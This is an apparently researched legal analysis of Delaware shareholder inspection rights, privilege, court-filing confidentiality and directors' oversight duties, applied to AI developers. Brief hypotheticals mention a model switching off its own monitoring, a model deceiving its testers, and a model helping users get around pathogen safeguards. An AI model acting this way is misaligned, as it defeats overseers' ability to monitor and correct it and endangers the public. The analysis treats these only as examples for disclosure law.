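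The outcome in *Keesling* was similar. The shareholder received board records and financial statements, and Mitchell denied his requests for emails and text messages. But if World Class Health had no formal board records about the proposed acquisition, it had to certify that none existed. A similar certificate from an AI developer, about a hazard that its staff had documented, would be valuable evidence that nobody had told the board about the hazard in writing, though it would not rule out a spoken warning.

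Magistrates, not vice chancellors, issued all six rulings. The additional records they granted were mainly financial. In *Dayforce* and *Keesling*, the company contested the case, and shareholders investigating possible wrongdoing received none of the informal communications they requested.

### Trade Desk and the older law

A better-known refusal of directors' emails came under the old statute, in a case against The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company that moved its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada in November 2024. Richard Scarantino, a shareholder, had served an inspection demand on October 21, 2024 (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025), almost four months before the cut-off. The company gave him nineteen documents totalling 521 pages (*DExit + Books & Records*, 2025), and he sued for more.

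A magistrate allowed Scarantino to inspect only formal board-level documents, and Scarantino asked a vice chancellor to review the decision. The older law governed the case, and under it inspection of informal materials such as emails was the exception (Morris James, 2026). Scarantino lost on the emails and appealed. In an order of June 26, 2026, three justices of the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed for the reasons the Court of Chancery had given in December 2025 (*Richard Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, 2026).

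The case shows that even before 2025, shareholders could not get directors' emails if the company's formal records were good enough. Senate Bill 21 made more difference to shareholders in companies whose formal records were not good enough, because they now have to prove much more before a judge can order the company to produce informal records.

### The case for the list and against it

Supporters of the amendments argue that inspection had grown beyond its original modest scope. Some judges had ordered productions almost as broad as full discovery, according to Holmes and colleagues, and Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) describes a concern that the process had become too burdensome for companies. Searching the emails of a dozen executives is expensive. With a fixed list of records, a company's lawyers know in advance what to collect.

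Shareholders also gain something from predictability. Wright cites commentators who described inspection cases as "trench warfare", with companies resisting legitimate requests on grounds with no plausible legal basis. He thought one apparent aim of the amendments was to get companies to hand over core board records without a lawsuit. The statute now clearly supports a pension fund's request for two years of safety committee minutes, if the fund also shows a proper purpose and a credible basis.

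Prickett Jones, a firm that represents shareholders, stresses by contrast that the bill substantially narrowed what they can obtain. The loss is greatest for safety information, because people usually write candid warnings to colleagues and managers, not to the board. The Boeing plant manager's letter about the 737 MAX would not be on the amended statute's list of records unless someone had given it to the directors in connection with a decision.

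The exception for additional records would probably not have helped a shareholder get that letter. A shareholder who had never heard of the letter would have struggled to prove that it existed, let alone that it was essential. If a newspaper had already printed it, the company could have replied that the information was available from another source. The exception is most useful when a shareholder has learned from a witness or a press report that particular warnings exist but does not know their contents.

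Supporters can fairly answer that the amendments don't affect discovery, so a shareholder with a strong enough case can still sue and get the emails that way. But shareholders usually built such cases through inspection. Under *Palantir*, a shareholder who found nothing about a danger in the minutes could ask to see the emails. Now the same shareholder will usually have to rely on the lack of any mention in the minutes as evidence that the board never discussed the danger.

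## When lawyers' confidentiality protects risk documents from shareholders

A shareholder who wins the right to inspect board minutes may still receive mostly blacked-out pages, because a company can withhold confidential discussions with its lawyers. In *Salberg v. Genworth* (2017), the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that the insurer Genworth had probably produced every document its shareholders asked for, but the redactions were so heavy that the documents were "of little value" to them.

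### Legal advice and safety reports

Companies rely on two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer that arise from the client's request for legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they reasonably expect litigation. These definitions come from *In re FirstEnergy Corp* (2025), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Ohio.

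Privilege therefore depends on why someone wrote to the lawyer. If the head of a safety team asks the general counsel whether a test result breaches a statute, the question and the answer are privileged. If she sends her monthly report to six colleagues and copies the general counsel, she hasn't asked for legal advice, so copying the lawyer shouldn't make the report privileged. The purpose is harder to determine with in-house lawyers because they also advise on business. In a September 2025 ruling published by Delaware Courts, a judge held that two witnesses who had testified about their in-house lawyer's advice had revealed only business information.

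Facts are not privileged, though communications about them may be. An engineer who saw a model switch off its own monitoring must say so if a shareholder's lawyer asks her under oath, even if she has told the company's lawyers, but she can refuse to repeat what she told them. This rule helps a shareholder much less in an inspection, which yields no testimony about events. If the board learned of the incident only from a privileged memo, a shareholder inspecting the board's papers might not learn of it.

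### The Garner exception

In the 1960s, shareholders of First American Life Insurance Company of Alabama sued the company and its managers over alleged fraud in the sale of its stock. They questioned a lawyer who had advised on the sale and later became the company's president. The company objected that his advice was privileged. The trial judge held that a company could not assert privilege against its own shareholders. The company, supported by the American Bar Association, argued that the privilege was absolute.

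Writing for the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, Godbold (1970) rejected both positions in *Garner v. Wolfinbarger*. He agreed that managers need legal advice and reasonably want to keep it from shareholders who might harass them. But he wrote that "management does not manage for itself" and that shareholders are the ultimate beneficiaries of its work. He found it hard to defend a rule that would let managers who own almost no stock hide legal advice from all the shareholders.

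He also drew on two older exceptions. A client who consults a lawyer to commit a crime or fraud gets no privilege, and two clients who share a lawyer cannot assert it against each other in a later dispute. Under the Garner exception, the company keeps its privilege unless shareholders who accuse it of acting against their interests show good cause to override it.

Godbold listed factors for a judge to weigh. The judge considers how many shareholders are bringing the claim, how much stock they hold and whether they are acting in good faith. The judge also considers whether the claim is "colorable", meaning plausible on its face, and whether it alleges a crime, some other illegality or conduct of doubtful legality. Other factors are whether the shareholders need the communication and could get the information elsewhere, whether they can identify it or are "blindly fishing", whether it dealt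 with past or future actions, whether it is advice about the lawsuit, and whether it would reveal trade secrets. The judge may read the documents privately before deciding.

### Walmart's investigation of itself

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the exception in 2014 in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Indiana Electrical Workers Pension Trust Fund IBEW*, a case about bribery in Mexico. In April 2012 *The New York Times* reported that Walmart's subsidiary there had bribed officials between 2002 and 2005 to speed up permits for new stores. The court's opinion (Holland, 2014) includes the shareholders' summary of the article.

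In September 2005, according to that summary, an executive of the subsidiary told Maritza Munich, general counsel of Walmart's international division, about the payments. An outside law firm proposed a thorough investigation, but senior leaders chose a two-week preliminary inquiry. The inquiry found "reasonable suspicion to believe that Mexican and USA laws have been violated". Executives then rebuked the investigators for being too aggressive and transferred the matter to the subsidiary's own general counsel, who had been one of the first targets. He cleared himself and his colleagues within weeks. Munich complained and resigned.

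An electrical workers' pension fund demanded records from Walmart in June 2012. Walmart produced more than 3,000 documents, most of them heavily redacted without explanation. After a trial on paper, Chancellor Leo Strine of the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered the company to produce much more. The court's *Final Order and Judgment* (2013) covered the files of twelve people over almost seven years, including officers' papers that had never gone to the board. Strine reasoned that if officers who reported to particular directors had received key information, it was reasonable to infer that they had passed it on.

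Walmart also had to produce the documents behind eighteen entries on its privilege log, the list of what it had withheld. Strine refused access to privileged documents from 2011 onward. He required the fund to keep the rest confidential and preserved Walmart's right to assert privilege against everyone else.

On appeal, Walmart argued that Delaware's highest court had never adopted Garner and that the exception had no place in a quick inspection case. Holland held that the exception applies in both inspection cases and ordinary shareholder suits, but described it as "narrow, exacting, and intended to be very difficult to satisfy". A judge must decide that a document falls within the scope of the inspection before considering privilege. The fund met the test largely because the alleged wrongdoing included how Walmart had conducted its investigation, and papers from outside the legal department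 were unlikely to explain Walmart's decisions about it.

Holland treated work product separately because Garner does not apply to it. Under the Court of Chancery's rules, a shareholder must show a substantial need for the material and an inability to get its equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the shareholder can get only "non-opinion" work product, so a lawyer's own views about a case stay protected. Strine had found a need for the privileged documents and the work product on much the same grounds, and Holland accepted this because the tests overlap.

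The fund's lawyers had also received an anonymous package of internal Walmart documents before they made their demand. Strine let them use those that the *Times* or members of Congress had posted online, but ordered them to return the other three or so because the sender's anonymity suggested theft. A leaked safety memo may therefore be more useful to a shareholder after a newspaper has published it.

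### Later refusals

Shareholders have often failed to repeat the Walmart fund's success. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a Federal Trade Commission case over users' privacy. Rhode Island's pension fund suspected the company had overpaid to protect its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from personal liability. A paper by Facebook's outside lawyers implied a maximum penalty of about $105 million. Facebook produced 2,931 documents, but its minutes were too heavily redacted to explain the decision.

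In *Employees' Retirement System of Rhode Island v. Facebook, Inc*, Slights (2021) ordered Facebook to produce non-privileged emails but refused the retirement fund's request for privileged documents. The fund's lawyer had conceded at trial that the non-privileged emails might tell the fund what it wanted to know. Slights noted that Delaware judges usually concentrate on whether shareholders have a colorable claim, whether they need the information and cannot get it elsewhere, and whether they have identified the documents precisely. He wrote that the second factor matters most.

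The same factor defeated a shareholder of Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion for In Camera Review and Motion to Compel* (2018), Vice Chancellor Tamika Montgomery-Reeves accepted that he had precisely identified the eleven documents he wanted and that his claim was colorable, because he had already shown a credible basis. But he explained in only one sentence why he could not get the information elsewhere, and he had already received sixty-four internal documents. She declined to review the eleven documents privately.

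In the Genworth case, most of the factors favoured the shareholders, according to the National Law Review. They still lost because the information was protected from discovery in a separate derivative suit between the same parties. In Oracle's case, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a refusal to give shareholders certain papers from a board committee's investigation, according to Mealey's *Delaware High Court Upholds Judgment, Discovery Ruling In Oracle Derivative Suit* (2025).

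Shareholders have a better chance of getting privileged documents when nothing else explains what happened. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *de Vries v. Diamante Del Mar LLC*, a company had surrendered its only asset, and its non-privileged documents contained no information about how or why it had done so. The judicial officer who heard the case recommended giving the investors some of the privileged documents.

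Privilege can also fail for reasons unrelated to Garner. Tesla had to produce its in-house lawyers' communications with Elon Musk about his 2018 pay package because he was negotiating against the company, as Sidley's *Court of Chancery Provides Reminder That Privilege Is Not Absolute* explains. In a 2023 ruling published by Delaware Courts, FairXchange could not assert privilege against investment funds over legal advice given while their representative sat on its board, because the company had taken none of the steps that would have preserved the privilege. A large investor with a seat on an AI developer's board might therefore see legal advice that no ordinary shareholder could get.

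The 2025 amendments to Section 220 seem not to have changed the Garner exception, but they make it harder to use. A shareholder seeking officers' files like most of those the Walmart fund won would now first have to satisfy the statute's exception for additional records, and then show good cause for any that were privileged.

The amendments also cast doubt on the reasoning in the Facebook case. Slights refused to give the fund the privileged documents partly because it would get ordinary emails instead. A shareholder who can no longer inspect such emails could argue that the privileged passages in the minutes are now the only source of the information. A judge might accept this argument, or might answer that the shareholder can seek the emails in discovery.

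### Counsel's memo and the test report

Suppose an AI developer's engineers find that a new model helps users get around safeguards against making a pathogen, and they write a test report. The general counsel then writes the board a memo on whether a statute requires the company to report the result to a regulator. The memo is privileged, so a shareholder would need the Garner exception to see it.

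| Factor | Walmart's investigation papers | Counsel's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A pension fund with a genuine stake | A long-term fund has a better chance than a campaigner with one share |
| Colorable claim | Walmart's own public statements raised concerns about legality | Needs evidence, such as a news report that the company missed a deadline |
| Need and availability | Only these papers could explain how the company handled the inquiry | Weak if the question is what the model did; strong if it is whether directors ignored legal advice |
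| Kind of wrongdoing | Alleged bribery, a crime | Serious only if the law actually required a report |
| Advice about the lawsuit itself | No, the lawyers wrote during the events | No, if counsel wrote before anyone threatened to sue |
| Identification | Specific entries on a privilege log | Easy, if the log gives a date and an author |
| Trade secrets | Walmart raised none | A likely objection, though a judge could allow redactions |

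The shareholder would probably lose without some evidence that the company had received the advice and failed to act on it. The memo adds little to the minutes if the regulator received a report on time. If the regulator received no report, the memo might be the only document showing whether the directors honestly believed they had no duty to report or knew they did. That would resemble Walmart's case, where the handling of a warning was itself under suspicion.

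The test report is not privileged. Engineers wrote it to decide whether the model was fit for release, and they would have written it even if the company had no lawyers. Attaching a copy to the memo does not make the original privileged. The company would have to produce the report in discovery if it were relevant to the claims. In an inspection, though, the "actions taken" limit on board papers might still keep it from the shareholder.

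### Investigations run by lawyers

A company could try to protect the tests as well by having its lawyers commission them. The case of FirstEnergy, an electricity company, shows how much protection a lawyer-led investigation can receive. In July 2020 federal prosecutors charged the Ohio politician Larry Householder over a bribery scheme that implicated FirstEnergy, and they subpoenaed the company. Its shares fell 45% the next day. Within a week the company and a committee of its board had hired separate law firms to investigate.

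Shareholders in a securities class action later asked for all the withheld documents from both investigations, and the trial judge ordered the company to produce them. According to *6th Circuit FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges* (Goldstein and Kutcher, 2025), he thought the company had investigated for business reasons, such as satisfying its auditor and deciding which executives to dismiss.

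The Sixth Circuit overturned the order in October 2025. For privilege, the judges asked whether the company had sought legal advice, and said it didn't matter that the company later used the advice for business decisions. They rejected the shareholders' argument that the law firms had merely gathered facts, writing that "there is no such thing as legal advice without facts". For work product, they asked whether the company had created the documents because of litigation. The shareholders had admitted that no investigation would have happened without the criminal case.

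FirstEnergy did not lose its protection by disclosing some conclusions in an agreement with prosecutors or by giving its auditor thousands of documents. Similarly, an AI developer that announced that outside lawyers had found no breach of its safety rules might still be able to withhold the analysis behind that finding.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Sixth Circuit Decision on Privilege and Work-Product Protections* (2025) draws the practical lesson that lawyers must direct the investigation and its legal purpose must be clear. Routine safety testing would struggle to meet that standard. A developer that tests every model before release, or has publicly promised to, can't easily argue that it ran the tests because of a lawsuit or mainly to get legal advice. Tests that lawyers order after an accident or a subpoena, to help them judge the company's liability, have a much better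 claim to protection, though the engineers' original logs would still be open to discovery.

The Sixth Circuit did not discuss Garner, so its decision does not settle what shareholders could get in a derivative suit in Delaware. California's courts are less receptive to the Garner exception, as the title of *Delaware Likes Garner/California Not So Much* (2014) suggests, so the choice of court could matter for developers based in California.

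### Candid advice or concealed hazards

The American Bar Association made the best case for strong privilege in *Garner*. It argued that lawyers must be free to tell a company plainly that a plan is unlawful, and that the threat of later disclosure would lead them to "hedge or soften their opinions". A general counsel who writes that a test result must go to the regulator does a lot of good if the company listens. Disclosure to one group of shareholders can also lead others to demand the same documents. After the trial judge's order in the FirstEnergy case, Ohio's advocate for utility customers demanded the same files for a separate proceeding.

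The Association had said that privilege was most necessary when a company goes ahead with a plan its lawyer has called unlawful. That is also when shareholders have the most reason to read the advice. Godbold answered that complete secrecy would encourage managers to ignore legal advice "with impunity".

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is much stronger for the lawyer's memo than for the test report. Developers need to know what their models can do to sell them, so most would keep testing without confidentiality. Investigations after an accident are harder to judge because employees may speak more openly to a lawyer, but the lawyer's file may then contain the only full account of the hazard. Godbold gave the public's interest as one reason for the exception, but none of his factors directly concerns how dangerous the hazard is to people outside the company.

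## How inspected documents reach the public

After removing privileged passages, a company sends the records to one shareholder and that shareholder's lawyers. Usually nobody else sees them, because the company first asks the shareholder to sign a confidentiality agreement. In October 2023, a trust that owned Amazon shares demanded records about the company's compliance with competition law. Amazon offered "a targeted set of materials" if the trust signed such an agreement, according to *Roberta Ann K.W. Wong Leung Revocable Trust v. Amazon.com, Inc* (David, 2025), the ruling that later settled the terms of the inspection.

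### Confidentiality agreements

Such an agreement limits who can see the records and how the shareholder can use them. It may also restrict where the shareholder can sue.

The leading case arose from a dispute over Boast, a clothing brand from the 1970s. Alex Tiger and John Dowling set out to revive it in 2010 and then fell out over how to run the business, according to Morris James. Tiger demanded records in December 2014 and rejected the company's proposed confidentiality agreement. The Court of Chancery, citing a presumption of confidentiality, ordered him to keep the records confidential indefinitely.

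In *Tiger v. Boast Apparel* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that inspected documents are not presumed confidential. *Confidentiality Agreement Not Always Required for Section 220 Demands* (2019) explains that judges may still order confidentiality, but an indefinite order should be the exception, and a shareholder need not show exigent circumstances to get something less. The justices nevertheless upheld the indefinite order against Tiger on the facts of his case, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies That Section 220 Books And Records Demands* (2019). Duane Morris' *Delaware Supreme Court Addresses Confidentiality of Corporate Books and Records* (2019) stresses that the court expected companies would often be able to justify some confidentiality for non-public information.

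Under *Tiger*, the company must show why it needs a restriction on disclosure, and the judge weighs the harm of disclosure against its benefits. In a later Delaware case, the company wanted an indefinite restriction and a judicial officer recommended two years. Even two years is a long time for an AI developer, which may have replaced the model in question by then.

The 2025 amendments may have weakened *Tiger*. Under the statute, a company now "may impose reasonable restrictions on the confidentiality, use, or distribution" of the records. This wording seems to let the company set restrictions first, where earlier it had to persuade a judge. But it does not specify who must prove that a restriction is reasonable, and a judge could still hold that permanent secrecy is usually unreasonable.

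### From a sealed complaint to a public opinion

Inspected records mostly become public through a lawsuit. The shareholder's lawyers choose the passages that help their case and quote them in a complaint. Because the confidentiality agreement still binds the lawyers, they file the complaint under seal, and the Court of Chancery's Rule 5.1 governs what the public can read.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Minnie Sarwal v. Nephrosant, Inc* (2023) quotes the court's public access rule, under which civil proceedings "are a matter of public record". A filer who wants to keep information confidential must therefore produce a redacted public version quickly. The notes to a revision of the rule, in the court's *Public Access to Documents Filed with the Court in Civil Actions*, give the filer until 3 p.m. on the day after filing to propose redactions. If no party files any, the Register in Chancery,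 who keeps the court's files, can publish a version.

The company has most of the control at this stage. It may add to the shareholder's proposed redactions, and the public version must include them unless the two sides agree on fewer. The rule allows redactions only for a narrow range of information, such as trade secrets and sensitive financial, business or personnel matters, as Fox Rothschild's *Good Cause Standard Analyzed for Designating Information as Confidential Under Rule 5.1* explains. But no judge checks the first set of redactions unless someone objects. Exhibits get even less scrutiny because the court doesn't routinely require public versions of them, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Chancery Court Balances Need for Confidential Court Filings Against Public-Access Rights*. A reader might therefore see only one quoted sentence from a board paper.

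Anyone can object to the sealing of a court document, including people who own no shares. Under the current text in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chapter II · Commencement Of Action*, the challenger files a notice identifying the sealed document, normally no sooner than ten days after the document was filed. The party that wants secrecy must then convince a judge that there is good cause for it, meaning that the harm from disclosure would outweigh the public's interest in access.

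A challenge to redactions can make more of a filing public before any ruling. When the broadcaster Al Jazeera sued AT&T over a contract to carry its channel, the public version of its complaint was so heavily redacted that several journalists objected. The two companies kept fighting for secrecy but filed a version with fewer redactions, Morris James reports.

In *GKC Strategic Value Master Fund, L.P., et al. v. Baker Hughes Incorporated*, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that an outsider's reason for challenging sealed exhibits was irrelevant to the duty to file a proper public version. The outsider wanted the exhibits to help it bring new litigation. The energy company's side responded with public versions that were entirely blacked out, which the judge called a "parody", according to Morris James.

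This rule can help shareholders in securities suits. George Troicky was suing the electric truck maker Lordstown Motors in federal court, where the PSLRA had halted discovery. Other shareholders had inspected Lordstown's records and used them in a Delaware complaint, so Troicky challenged the redactions in that complaint. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2022) called his motives "obvious" and said it had to decide whether there was good cause for the redactions regardless of why he had challenged them.

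A promise of confidentiality is not by itself good cause for sealing a court filing. In a dispute described in Mondaq's *Chancery Determines That Arbitration Filings Are Not Confidential Under Rule 5.1*, one side relied on a contract's confidentiality clause, but the judge ordered the complaint and its exhibits unsealed. By the same reasoning, an inspection agreement can stop a shareholder from handing out board minutes but should not keep the passages quoted in a complaint sealed. A party who wants to keep older documents sealed must also overcome a presumption that they are stale, as Beck and Horn (2014) explain in *Recent Chancery Court Guidance on Rule 5.1*.

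An AI developer would have some strong objections to disclosure. A test report might describe how users got around a model's safeguards, for example, and publishing the method could help others repeat it. A judge could probably consider this danger, because the rule weighs the harm disclosure would cause to anyone, not just to the company. The fair result would be to redact the method but leave in the date the directors heard about it.

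The complaint over the 737 MAX crashes became public in February 2021, seven months before Vice Chancellor Zurn decided whether the suit could proceed. Her opinion then made more details public. Judges choose what to quote when they explain a ruling, and they publish facts from inspected records even when the shareholders lose. The public knows how often Boeing's safety committee met before and after the door plug accident because Zurn relied on those meetings when she dismissed a later suit.

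Testimony can also become public at later stages of a lawsuit. In September 2025 a news organisation was seeking material from a Delaware trial, including deposition transcripts. In a ruling published by Delaware Courts, the judge held that the portions of the transcripts the parties had used in the case had become filed documents, and gave the parties ten days to file public versions. The unused portions remained unavailable.

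### Putting the rest of the records before the judge

On a motion to dismiss, a judge normally looks only at the complaint. Under incorporation by reference, a document counts as part of the complaint, so the defendants can ask the judge to read the whole document.

The amended statute lets a company require that everything it produces be treated as part of any resulting complaint. If a complaint quoted March minutes in which directors heard that a model had deceived its testers, the company could respond with the April minutes, in which they postponed the model's release. The practice is older than the amendments, and Amazon and the trust accepted such a term although the new statute did not apply to them.

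Holmes and colleagues, who advise companies, value the term because it stops shareholders from quoting selectively. They expect it to be especially useful in oversight suits, where the two sides often dispute whether the board had a reporting system at all. But they warn companies not to redact too much, since heavy redactions can hurt a company on a motion to dismiss. (A blacked-out page can't show that the directors did anything.)

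Incorporation by reference encourages the company to file records that the shareholder left out, which may give the public a fairer picture of the board. But the company usually files these records as exhibits, so a reader may have to challenge their confidentiality to see them.

### Amazon and the choice of court

Amazon also wanted the trust to promise to use the records in litigation only in Delaware. The trust refused and sued for inspection. In May 2024 David, then a magistrate, found no credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. Two days later Amazon adopted a bylaw requiring shareholders to bring derivative suits in the Court of Chancery. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the trust in July 2025 and sent the case back for a decision on the terms.

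David, by now a vice chancellor, granted the trust formal board materials from July 2021 onwards about competition law in the United States and Italy, and imposed the restriction Amazon wanted. She noted that the company had received at least four demands about similar conduct, which created a risk of lawsuits in different courts with inconsistent results. She also relied on the new bylaw. In her view the condition limits only where the trust can sue and "does not restrict what Plaintiff can do with the books and records". Delaware Business Court Insider (2025) advises shareholders to expect such a condition unless they can give a legitimate reason for suing elsewhere.

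The Wong Leung Revocable Trust appealed. Its *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2026) argues that the Delaware Supreme Court has allowed these restrictions only "cautiously", where the facts amply support them, and that Amazon should not benefit from a bylaw it adopted after the trial. It also objects that the order makes no exception for defendants outside the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts.

Its best argument comes from the Walmart litigation. Shareholders won their inspection case over the Mexican bribery allegations and an appeal, but a federal court in Arkansas dismissed a similar suit by other shareholders before their own suit over the allegations was decided. Delaware's courts then treated the matter as settled. The Delaware Supreme Court said the shareholders who had sought the records should have taken steps to protect themselves, such as joining the Arkansas case. A shareholder under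 Amazon's restriction could not use the records to take such steps without first asking the Court of Chancery to change its order, and the other case might end while they waited.

Amazon's *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2026) replies that the trust can still ask for a change if it needs one, and that it has identified no present need to sue elsewhere. Deposition testimony also helps the company. Asked whether the trust would still oppose the restriction if Amazon had a Delaware bylaw, the trust's representative answered, "No, I would not."

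The Delaware Supreme Court heard both sides on September 30, 2026, and Law360's *Amazon, Investor Clash Over Del. Forum Limits On Records* summarises their positions. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

The restriction does not make the records secret, since Rule 5.1 would apply to any complaint filed in Delaware, but it could keep them out of other cases. The trust describes the order as limiting the use of the records to litigation in the Court of Chancery. If so, a shareholder who found proof in the minutes that executives had misled investors could not quote it in a federal securities complaint until someone had made it public in Delaware.

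### Regulators, legislators and journalists

A shareholder who has signed a typical confidentiality agreement can't give the records to a journalist, and probably can't give them to a legislator either. Delaware judges don't seem to have decided whether a ban on telling a safety regulator about a serious hazard would be a reasonable restriction under the amended statute. David's remark that the trust was still free to use Amazon's records as it chose concerned only the choice of court, and the trust still had a separate duty of confidentiality.

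In an important exception, the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower rules forbid anyone to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from reporting a possible securities violation to the Commission. This would help a shareholder who had found evidence of misleading statements to investors, but it would not clearly help one who had found a dangerous test result that the company had made no public statement about.

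A pension fund's safest course is to negotiate the confidentiality agreement before signing it. The fund could ask for permission to show the records to named agencies, or for the confidentiality to expire on a fixed date. If the company refused, the fund could ask a judge to weigh the benefit of disclosure, as *Tiger* requires, though that might take a long time. A fund that has already signed can wait for the public version of a complaint, which anyone may share.

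### Publicity and the records that stay private

Directors rarely pay anything themselves in these suits. Shapira (2022), in *Max Oversight Duties*, cites a count of thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors of public companies paid out of their own pockets. He argues such payments are the wrong measure of the suits' effect. Inspection gives shareholders enough detail to get past a motion to dismiss, and the judge's opinion then changes what lawyers advise boards and how journalists write about the directors. The settlement also matters, but he thinks corporate law guides behaviour more through norms and reputations than through legal sanctions.

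The 737 MAX case is his main example. The shareholders had inspected more than 44,000 documents, totaling 630,000 pages. Boeing settled two months after the judge let the suit proceed, before discovery had begun, so the public learned about the board's conduct from the complaint and the judge's opinion.

Shapira is probably right that publicity does more than damages to discipline directors, but the Boeing case is a favourable example for his argument. He acknowledges that the complaint also drew on investigative journalism and congressional hearings, which had separately obtained internal documents. Inspection added evidence about the board to a scandal that was already public. Because the case settled early, whatever discovery would have uncovered stayed private.

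Most inspections attract no such attention. Shareholders and companies usually agree on terms without going to court, according to the Wong Leung Revocable Trust brief, and unless a suit follows, there is no filing to unseal. Nobody seems to know what share of these document productions ever becomes public. Those that do are unrepresentative, because lawyers sue when they find something damaging. If a shareholder inspected an AI developer's records and found a careful board, or found alarming records that were too thin to support a claim of bad faith, the public would probably never hear of it.

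Shapira also wrote before the 2025 amendments, when judges allowed broader inspections. Dayforce's shareholders received fifty-four documents, and a complaint based on so few records can reveal much less than the one against Boeing did.

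## When directors are liable for failing to oversee risk

How much evidence a shareholder needs from inspected records depends on what judges require in an oversight complaint. Delaware judges have developed those requirements over several decades, mostly in suits involving companies whose employees broke the law.

### Caremark and Stone

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court cleared the directors of Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer whose employees had violated antitrust law. It held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage".

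Allen (1996) read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It had consulting and research contracts with doctors, some of whom referred patients to it. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of Medicare or Medicaid patients. After a federal grand jury indicted the company in August 1994, shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. The company later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total.

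Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them timely and accurate information. He reasoned that a board can't supervise a business it knows nothing about. He added that no sensible director could ignore the federal sentencing guidelines, which had raised the penalties for corporate crimes and offered leniency to companies with compliance programmes. But the board may decide how detailed the system should be, and no system catches everything. Directors are therefore liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

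He thought this high bar was good for shareholders because capable people would otherwise be less willing to join boards. He also warned that directors who might have to pay for losses from bad decisions would choose safer projects than diversified investors want.

Shareholders gained little from the case that established the duty. Both sides had asked Allen to approve a settlement that created a new compliance committee and required no payment from the directors. He agreed because the claims had very little chance of success and experts had told the board that the contracts were lawful, though contestable.

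Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, Holland (2006) adopted Allen's standard on behalf of the Delaware Supreme Court. Two swindlers had used accounts at AmSouth, a bank, to run a Ponzi scheme. The bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because its employees had failed to file the suspicious-transaction reports that federal law requires. The shareholders admitted that no warnings had reached the directors, but argued that the board had never set up a proper reporting system. But the consultant's report they relied on in their complaint described a compliance department of nineteen people and annual presentations to the board. Holland upheld the dismissal and wrote that the shareholders were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

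He also treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, whereas Allen had treated it as part of the duty of care. A shareholder therefore has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, but a charter clause that excuses carelessness does not protect them.

Under *Stone*, directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they had one but consciously failed to monitor it. Lawyers call the first an information-systems claim. Shareholders usually try to prove the second by showing that the directors ignored red flags. In either case, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job.

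### Blue Bell's missing reports

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the leading example of an information-systems claim. In early 2015 a listeria outbreak killed three people and forced Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its workforce. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, also titled *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. A shareholder who inspected the company's records said the board's minutes for that year never mentioned the reports.

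Blue Bell's safety controls included a sanitation manual, written procedures for complaints, and regular reports to the board from its head of plant operations. The trial judge dismissed the suit because he thought the shareholder was complaining that these controls had not worked well. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. The board had no committee for food safety, and it heard about the subject only when managers chose to raise it. Directors have wide freedom to design a reporting system, but they must at least try to create one at board level for the company's central compliance risks.

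### What Clovis's directors were shown

Slights (2019) applied the other half of the test a few months later, in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Clovis had no drugs on the market and depended on investors' money. Its best prospect was Roci, a treatment for lung cancer. Under the rules of Roci's trial, a patient counted as responding only if a second scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk.

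Clovis told investors that about 60% of patients had responded. According to the complaint, the directors began seeing reports in June 2014 that this figure included unconfirmed responses, and one later presentation labelled it "Unconfirmed". In February 2015 they signed an annual report that repeated the inflated figures. In November, Clovis published the correct rate, which was as low as 28 to 34%, and its share price fell 70%.

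Clovis's board had a committee responsible for compliance with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and the board discussed Roci for hours. The plaintiffs therefore couldn't show that the company had no reporting system, but they could use those discussions as evidence that the directors had seen red flags. Slights let the claim proceed because the directors had allegedly seen that the company was breaking the trial's rules and done nothing.

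The board included experienced drug executives and a Harvard professor who had led clinical trials, so its members almost certainly knew what "unconfirmed" meant. An AI developer's directors could more plausibly say they had misunderstood a test result if they were less familiar with the technology.

### Officers and the Teligent case

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting systems in their own areas, and they must deal with red flags or report them to more senior officers or the board. The head of safety testing at an AI developer would therefore have to act on an alarming result, while the head of sales generally would not.

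*Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (McCormick, 2025) applied these rules to Teligent, a generic drug maker that went bankrupt in 2021 after years of failed FDA inspections. No board committee dealt with FDA compliance. The audit committee met thirty times between 2017 and 2021, and the subject never appears in its minutes. Before a board meeting in September 2016, the chief executive asked whether the slides should mention a recent inspection, and the chief scientific officer replied, "my view is no". In 2019 the chief executive wrote that he would "prefer almost to drywall it off", referring to part of a plant that inspectors were about to visit.

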